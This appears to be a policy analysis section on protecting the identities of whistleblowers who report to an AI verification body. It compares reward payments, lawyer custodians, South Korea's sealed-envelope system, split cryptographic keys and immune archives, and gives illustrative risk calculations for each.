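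The SEC can look for this kind of fraud because it knows whom it pays, and Congress requires it to provide audited accounts of the fund. Crime Stoppers keeps a paper trail without names, consisting of the board's decision, the bank's initialed letter and any unclaimed checks. A dishonest coordinator could still invent a tipster, but would gain only a few hundred dollars each time.

Without names, auditors of an AI verification body could still confirm that the reporter had lodged the key before the body had its own evidence, that inspectors used something in the report, that the reward followed a published scale, and that the payment went to the account in the signed claim. In the analyst's case, they could also check who had opened the heat images before the report arrived. They could not check who owned the account, so they would miss an analyst who had passed the idea to a friend.

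Someone therefore has to see the recipient's name before a large payment. That person could compare it with the staff list and the sanctions lists, record only that the checks found nothing, and keep no copy of the name. But later auditors would have to trust that record, and a member state that disliked the program could call the program a slush fund. The body could give the task to an outside custodian, but that would add another place where the name might leak.

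### Paying nothing, or paying for a name at the end

The simplest way to avoid a payment trail is to pay no rewards. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. In the pharmaceutical study they cite, whistleblowers who could have won 15–25% of the money recovered gave integrity, justice and altruism as their top three motives. Payment might weaken such motives, but Beri and Baker say that experiments on this have had conflicting results, and they conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. The evidence on motives comes from people who reported, so it can't show how many others would have reported for money.

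A body without cash rewards could still offer the asylum promised in the draft treaty, and the host country could add housing and an income. Whistleblowers have to give their names to get asylum anyway, so this support would put no additional names on file.

The body could also offer cash and let reporters decide, after their report is confirmed, whether to give up their anonymity for it. By then the reporter would know that the report had succeeded and might already have left the country. The formula from "Never collecting identities compared with deleting them" shows how much this arrangement could reduce the risk, assuming a 5% yearly chance of a breach and a dwell time of 124 days. Nova Scotia Crime Stoppers' *Anonymity Guaranteed / Disclaimer* similarly lets a tipster waive the legal protection of their identity after getting full legal advice.

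| Who gives a name | Names a year | How long the body keeps them | Reporters exposed per breach | Expected exposures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reporter, when reporting | 40 | 90 days | 23 | 1.2 |
| Only people it pays | 4 | 90 days | 2 | 0.1 |
| Only people it pays | 4 | 7 years | 29 | 1.5 |

As with asylum requests, the body would expose few people if it asked for few names and deleted them after 90 days. But if accounting rules made it keep payment records for seven years, it would expose more people on average than if it asked all 40 reporters for their names and deleted them quickly. The records would cover only people whose reports had proved true, and those are the people an accused government would most want to find. The body would therefore need special accounting rules that let it delete the name and keep the amount.

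Unlike the SEC, the body should also decide whether to pay, and how much, before it asks for a name. The public key is enough for that decision. If the body asked for names first and had the SEC's ratio of denials to awards, then for four reporters paid each year, about 23 others would give their names and get nothing.

A 90-day deadline for claims would not suit a reporter who still lives under the accused government. The body could hold the money for 20 years in case the reporter emigrates or the government changes, because keeping an unclaimed public key reveals nothing new about its owner. A reporter who died before claiming the money could leave the 12 words to a relative, who would need to know what they were for.

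## Letting someone else hold the identity

If nobody has a reporter's name, it is hard to check who receives a large reward or to notice if the police arrest the reporter. These problems concern only a few reporters, usually months or years after the report. The verification body could therefore leave the name with a custodian, an outside person or organization that holds it for the body, and keep the report and the coded mailbox itself. A thief who broke into one of them would get either unsigned reports or names without reports, as long as the custodian kept no copies of the reports.

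### Lawyers and nonprofit groups

The reporter's own lawyer is the simplest custodian. The lawyer checks the client's identity, submits the report, passes on questions and holds the client's name. The SEC requires anonymous reporters who want a reward to use a lawyer in this way. Unlike a mailbox, a lawyer can also warn a client that a detail in the draft would identify them, or notice that the client has stopped answering the phone.

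A lawyer can also vouch for a client, which would help the builders and guards of a hidden data center, who couldn't use cryptographic proof of employment. The lawyer could check a guard's badge and payslips, then give the body a signed statement that the client works at the site. The body would have to take the lawyer's word, so the statement would be more credible if lawyers could be disbarred for lying.

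A nonprofit group could do this work for many reporters. AIWI connects AI insiders with pro bono lawyers, and insiders can approach it without giving a name. According to Developments Today, Psst is building relationships with intermediaries who can judge whether a report is believable without exposing the person who made it. A specialist group would get better at judging reports about AI, but its client list would be more dangerous than a general law firm's because everyone on it would be an AI insider with something to report.

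Some reporting software includes a custodian role. GlobaLeaks' *Additional users* lists "custodian" as a type of user, and the program treats access to a reporter's identity as an optional feature. But a custodian with an account on the body's server isn't really outside the body, and an intruder who took over the server might get the names as well as the reports.

### South Korea's sealed envelopes

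A body can also keep a name in its own building and promise not to read it. South Korea has a law for this. Its Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act normally requires reporters to give their name, resident registration number, address and contact details, but Article 8-2 makes an exception for people who report through a lawyer. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which runs the system, explains the procedure in a commentary hosted by KRILA, a Korean research institute:

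1. The lawyer files the report under the lawyer's own name. Only the commission may receive reports of this kind.
2. The lawyer also hands over the reporter's personal details, evidence that this person is the reporter, and a power of attorney.
3. Staff put these papers in an envelope, stamp it with an official seal and lock it in a cabinet used only for such envelopes. One official is responsible for them and keeps a log of anyone who views the contents.
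4. If the commission passes the case to investigators, the envelope stays behind unless the reporter agrees to be identified.
5. The commission may open the envelope only with the reporter's consent, even to pay a reward.

The weak point is intake, where a clerk may see the whistleblower's name while checking the papers. If the lawyer says those papers are in a separate envelope, the clerk accepts the envelope unopened. A verification body could require a separate envelope.

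In South Korea, the sealed envelope gives reporters legal protection they wouldn't have if they reported anonymously. The commission doesn't treat an anonymous letter as a report under the act, so if an employer later works out who sent it, the sender can't claim the act's protection. A report through a lawyer counts as a named report. An AI verification body could do the same for asylum claims. The envelope would show who made the report and when, and the reporter couldn't forget it as they might a memorized code.

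According to Farzan (2026), in *Heard About Korea's 'No Name, No Fear' System?*, the commission also pays the legal costs and appoints a panel of up to 100 lawyers recommended by the head of the national bar association. The arrangement was still in the March 2024 version of the act, as Article 8-2 (KLRI, 2024), and South Korea has extended the method to reports of corruption, according to Asia Business Daily's *Corruption Acts Can Also Be Reported by Lawyers Like Public Interest Reports*. Another Korean agency, which investigates crimes by senior officials, chose a different design. In April 2026 it opened a reporting center that keeps people anonymous from the first report to the outcome, according to CIO's *고위공직자범죄 내부고발 익명신고센터 개소* (2026).

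Korean law punishes people who reveal a reporter's identity with up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $36,000. IAACA's *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (2025) describes a compliance officer at an asset management company who reported the chief executive for investing in a firm partly owned by his wife. The chief executive told his staff and his successor who had reported him, and the commission referred him to prosecutors. An envelope might not have helped this officer, since an asset management company may have only one or two compliance officers. The penalty also comes after the exposure, and a government that exposed a reporter would be unlikely to prosecute itself.

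Like original reports kept in a safe, paper envelopes at a verification body would be out of a foreign hacker's reach unless someone scanned them, but a dishonest employee could still open them. Auditors could inspect the seals every few months, but they would find a broken seal only after the identity had been exposed.

### Splitting a key among three holders

A custodian can be several organizations that can read the name only by cooperating. The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979 and later helped to invent the ring signature. It works like this when any two of three holders should be able to open the file:

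1. The reporter's device writes a short record with the name and an emergency contact, and encrypts it with a random key, which is a long number. The body stores the encrypted record.
2. The device picks a random straight line on a graph whose height at position 0 equals the key. If the key were 7 and the line rose by 3 at each step, its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 would be 10, 13 and 16.
3. The device sends one of these heights to each holder, for example a law firm in Switzerland, a charity in Norway and a university in Brazil. It then erases the key and the line.
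4. To open the record, two holders put their heights together. From 10 at position 1 and 16 at position 3, anyone can work out that the line rises by 3 a step and therefore starts at 7.

A single holder learns nothing, because a line from any starting height can pass through that holder's point. Real software uses numbers with dozens of digits and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the size of a part gives no hint either. To require all three holders, the device uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

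Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of a breach each year and a 5% chance of losing its part, for example because a disk fails or the only person with the password dies. Assume also that the thief already has the encrypted record.

| Who can open the record | Chance a year that a thief can read the name | Chance a year that nobody can read it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
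| All three together | 0.1% | 14% |

For the middle row, the chance that a thief breaches two particular holders but not the third is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. There are three such pairs, which makes 2.7%, and the chance of breaching all three adds 0.1%. The same calculation with 5% in place of 10% gives the chance of loss. Requiring any two of three makes both theft and loss less likely than with a single holder. Requiring all three almost eliminates theft, but one careless holder can then destroy the record.

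The weakest assumption behind these figures is that breaches happen independently. A reporter has most reason to fear theft by the accused government, and a government that can hack a law firm can probably also hack a charity and a university. The next table keeps each holder's yearly risk at 10% but assumes that part of it comes from one state breaking into all three at once.

| Chance a year that one state breaches all three | One holder alone | Any two of three | All three together |
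|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If half of the danger comes from such a state, splitting the key cuts the risk by less than half instead of by almost three quarters. In the bottom row, all of the danger comes from such a state, so splitting doesn't prevent any theft, and the three-holder version still has a 14% chance of losing the record. Holders could reduce the overlap by using different software and keeping their parts on paper, so that a state would need agents in several countries.

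A thief could also steal one part this year and another in five years. Over ten years, a single holder with a 10% yearly risk has a 65% chance of at least one breach. With three holders who never changed their parts, the chance that a thief collected two of them would be higher, at 72%. The holders can reduce this risk by replacing the parts every year. They jointly draw a new random line that starts at the same key, using a procedure that never reveals the key to any of them, and destroy the old parts. Parts stolen in different years then can't be combined to recover the key, and the ten-year risk of theft falls to 25%. Yearly replacement also replaces lost parts, cutting the ten-year chance that nobody can open the record from 35% to 7%. But three small organizations would have to do this reliably for a decade, for every reporter.

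Splitting a key doesn't protect the name before the device encrypts it or after the holders decrypt it. Any two holders could also open a record without telling anyone, so the reporter has to trust that no two of them will collude.

### Whether a lawyer is an easier target than the body

A government that can't get into the verification body may try the custodian instead. Even large law firms with good security have had serious breaches. Hafnium, a hacking group linked to China, broke into the Washington firm Covington & Burling and affected nearly 300 of its client companies, according to Insurance Journal (2023). A whistleblower lawyer with a small practice would probably be easier to hack.

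Spreading the names among many lawyers doesn't reduce the expected number of exposures. Suppose the 40 people who report each year leave their names with 20 different lawyers, each with a 10% chance of a breach a year, compared with 5% for the body. Under the formula used earlier, with names kept for 90 days and a dwell time of 124 days, hackers would expose an average of 2.3 reporters a year, compared with 1.2 if the body held the names. At least one lawyer would suffer a breach in 88% of years. But a typical breach would expose one person instead of 23, so one breach would be less likely to close the whole channel.

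How long lawyers keep their files matters more than how many lawyers there are. Professional rules often require lawyers to keep client files for years after a case ends. If they kept names for five years, the expected number of exposures would rise from 2.3 to 21 a year. The agreement would have to exempt these files from such rules, or the lawyers would accumulate the long-lasting list of names that the body had avoided keeping.

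The accused government also has to know which lawyers to attack. A published panel like South Korea's would give it a list of at most 100 targets. A reporter who picked an ordinary divorce lawyer would be harder to find, although that lawyer might not know how to deal with a treaty body. If only the four reporters a year who might need money or asylum used a lawyer, the expected number of exposures would be about 0.2 a year with 90-day deletion, even with the lawyers' higher risk of a breach.

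### Court orders and immune archives

After the break-in at Covington, the SEC also threatened the secrecy of the firm's clients. It demanded the names of the affected companies to find out whether anyone had traded shares on the stolen information, and sued when the firm refused. Covington argued that naming clients would breach attorney-client privilege, its duty of confidentiality and the clients' privacy, according to Troutman Pepper (2023). The judge called the SEC's demand too broad but ordered the firm to name the seven clients whose market-sensitive information the hackers might have seen. The firm settled by naming six. The seventh client objected, and its name stayed secret, according to ABA Journal's *Covington settles SEC suit demanding names of clients affected by data breach*.

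Those clients were public companies, and a judge might be more protective of a person who could go to prison. But the case shows that privilege doesn't always cover the fact that someone is a client, which is what a reporter's lawyer would need to hide. The lawyer's location also matters, because an accused government could order a lawyer in its own territory to talk. If it had charged the reporter with stealing trade secrets, it could also ask friendly governments to compel lawyers in their territory.

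International organizations are much better protected. The clearest example is the Supreme Court of Canada's *World Bank Group v. Wallace* (2016). The World Bank's integrity unit had sent the Canadian police emails suggesting corruption in the award of a contract, and the police used them to get permission for wiretaps. The accused, including representatives of the engineering company SNC-Lavalin, asked for the Bank's records so they could challenge the wiretaps. According to Law Times' *Partial voluntary disclosure of documents did not amount to waiver of immunity*, the sergeant who wrote the police affidavits had made no handwritten notes and lost all the emails. The trial judge ordered the Bank to produce documents, reasoning that it had given up its immunity by taking part in the police investigation.

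The Supreme Court unanimously overruled him. It held that the Bank's investigation files stay immune even after the Bank has shared information with police who relied on it, according to Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court Sustains Protections for World Bank Information Sharing*. The immunity covers all the Bank's records, not just its historical archives. A verification body with the same protection could pass a tip to national police without opening the rest of its files to a court.

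The BCCLA, a Canadian civil liberties group, had argued for the opposite result. It worried that an organization could start a criminal case with its findings and then withhold files that might help the accused. This is a serious objection to immune archives in general, but weaker for a whistleblower's name, because the body can hand over the evidence in a file without saying who provided it.

Immunity wouldn't automatically extend to a custodian. The Canadian immunity protects records that the World Bank Group holds, and Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* explains that it applied because the federal government had granted it by law. A law firm that kept a name for the verification body would have no obvious claim to that immunity. Article X of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It obliges the agency and the states to protect identities, but it doesn't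 mention lawyers or nonprofits that hold them. The founders could add a clause that treats records held on the agency's behalf as its archives, but each custodian's country would have to put the clause into national law.

A split key could avoid this problem. The reporter's device could divide the key into two halves, neither of which works without the other. It could give one half to the body and copies of the other to two outside custodians. A court could force both custodians to hand over everything they had and still not get the name, because the body's half would be in its immune archives. With the same assumed figures, a thief would have a 1.9% chance a year of reading the name, and the chance that nobody could read it would be 5.2%, mostly because the body might lose its half. That risk of loss is higher than if any two of three holders could open the record, but the body could keep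 a spare copy of its half in a safe in another city. This design seems to suit a verification body better than three outside holders, as long as the body's members respect its immunity.

### Who decides when to open the file

A custodian needs a rule for when to reveal a whistleblower's name, because the name can't protect anyone if nobody can use it. The Korean rule, that only the reporter can consent, is simple and hard to abuse, but it fails when the reporter is in prison. Worse, police could force a suspect in custody to sign a consent form, and the custodian's reply would confirm that the suspect was the reporter. Custodians should therefore ignore consent from anyone in custody and, if asked, refuse to say whether they hold a file.

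The reporter could instead leave instructions for the custodian to open the file if, for example, a particular relative sends an agreed phrase or the reporter misses two monthly check-ins in a row. Requiring two misses reduces false alarms. If 40 reporters each forget 5% of their check-ins, the custodian would get 24 false alarms a year if one miss were enough, but only about one if two consecutive misses were required. However, a real arrest could go unnoticed for up to two months, and each check-in leaves a trace, such as a login to the mailbox.

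With a sealed or encrypted file, the custodian also needs to know which file to open. Suppose the police arrest an engineer at the developer with 400 staff, and the newspapers print the engineer's name. The body's files carry only codes, so its staff couldn't tell whether one belonged to the engineer without opening them all. Writing a hash of each name on the outside wouldn't help, because a thief could hash all 400 names on the staff list and compare the results. A missed check-in would identify the file because each check-in is tied to a code. A lawyer who knows the client personally and reads the news would also know which file to open, which is the best reason to prefer a human custodian to an envelope.

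The custodian would come under pressure to open files for other reasons. Council members might want to know who had accused their ally, and an investigator with a weak case might want to look into the reporter's past. The agreement should list the permitted reasons and exclude these. It should also leave the decision to the custodian, because some Council members are governments with an interest in the outcome.

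Rewards are easier because the reporter is free to consent. The body could pay the reporter's lawyer, who would do the staff-list and sanctions checks before passing the money on. The body's accounts would then show only the lawyer's name, though the lawyer might have to keep a record of the payment for years.

### Four designs compared

In a named file, the body holds the reporter's name. In the other designs, the body holds it in a sealed paper envelope, an outside custodian holds it, or nobody does. The body has the text of the report in every design, so a custodian can't protect a reporter whose identity is clear from the text.

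| | Named file | Sealed file | Outside custodian | No identity anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | Thief gets every name on file | Hacker gets no names, but a burglar could | Thief has to breach the custodian, or enough holders of a split key | No names to steal |
| **Insider leak** | Any officer with access can copy names | Someone with access to the cabinet can open envelopes | Custodian's staff can leak, or key holders can collude | No names to leak |
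| **Court order** | Archives usually immune, though member states may press for names | Archives usually immune, and staff can say that they haven't read the name | National courts can order disclosure unless the agreement extends immunity | No names to hand over |
| **Re-contact** | Staff call the reporter | Lawyer or mailbox | Custodian or mailbox | Mailbox, if the reporter returns |
| **Credibility** | Staff can look into the reporter's background | Lawyer can vouch for the reporter | Custodian can vouch for the reporter | Credentials, documents and knowledge tests |
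| **Reward** | Easy to pay and audit | Staff open the envelope with the reporter's consent | Custodian checks the recipient and passes on the money | Signed claim, but payment creates a name |
| **Protection** | Body can act at the first sign of danger | Envelope proves who reported, but staff may not know which one to open | A lawyer who knows the reporter can raise the alarm | Reporter or a relative has to come forward with the code |
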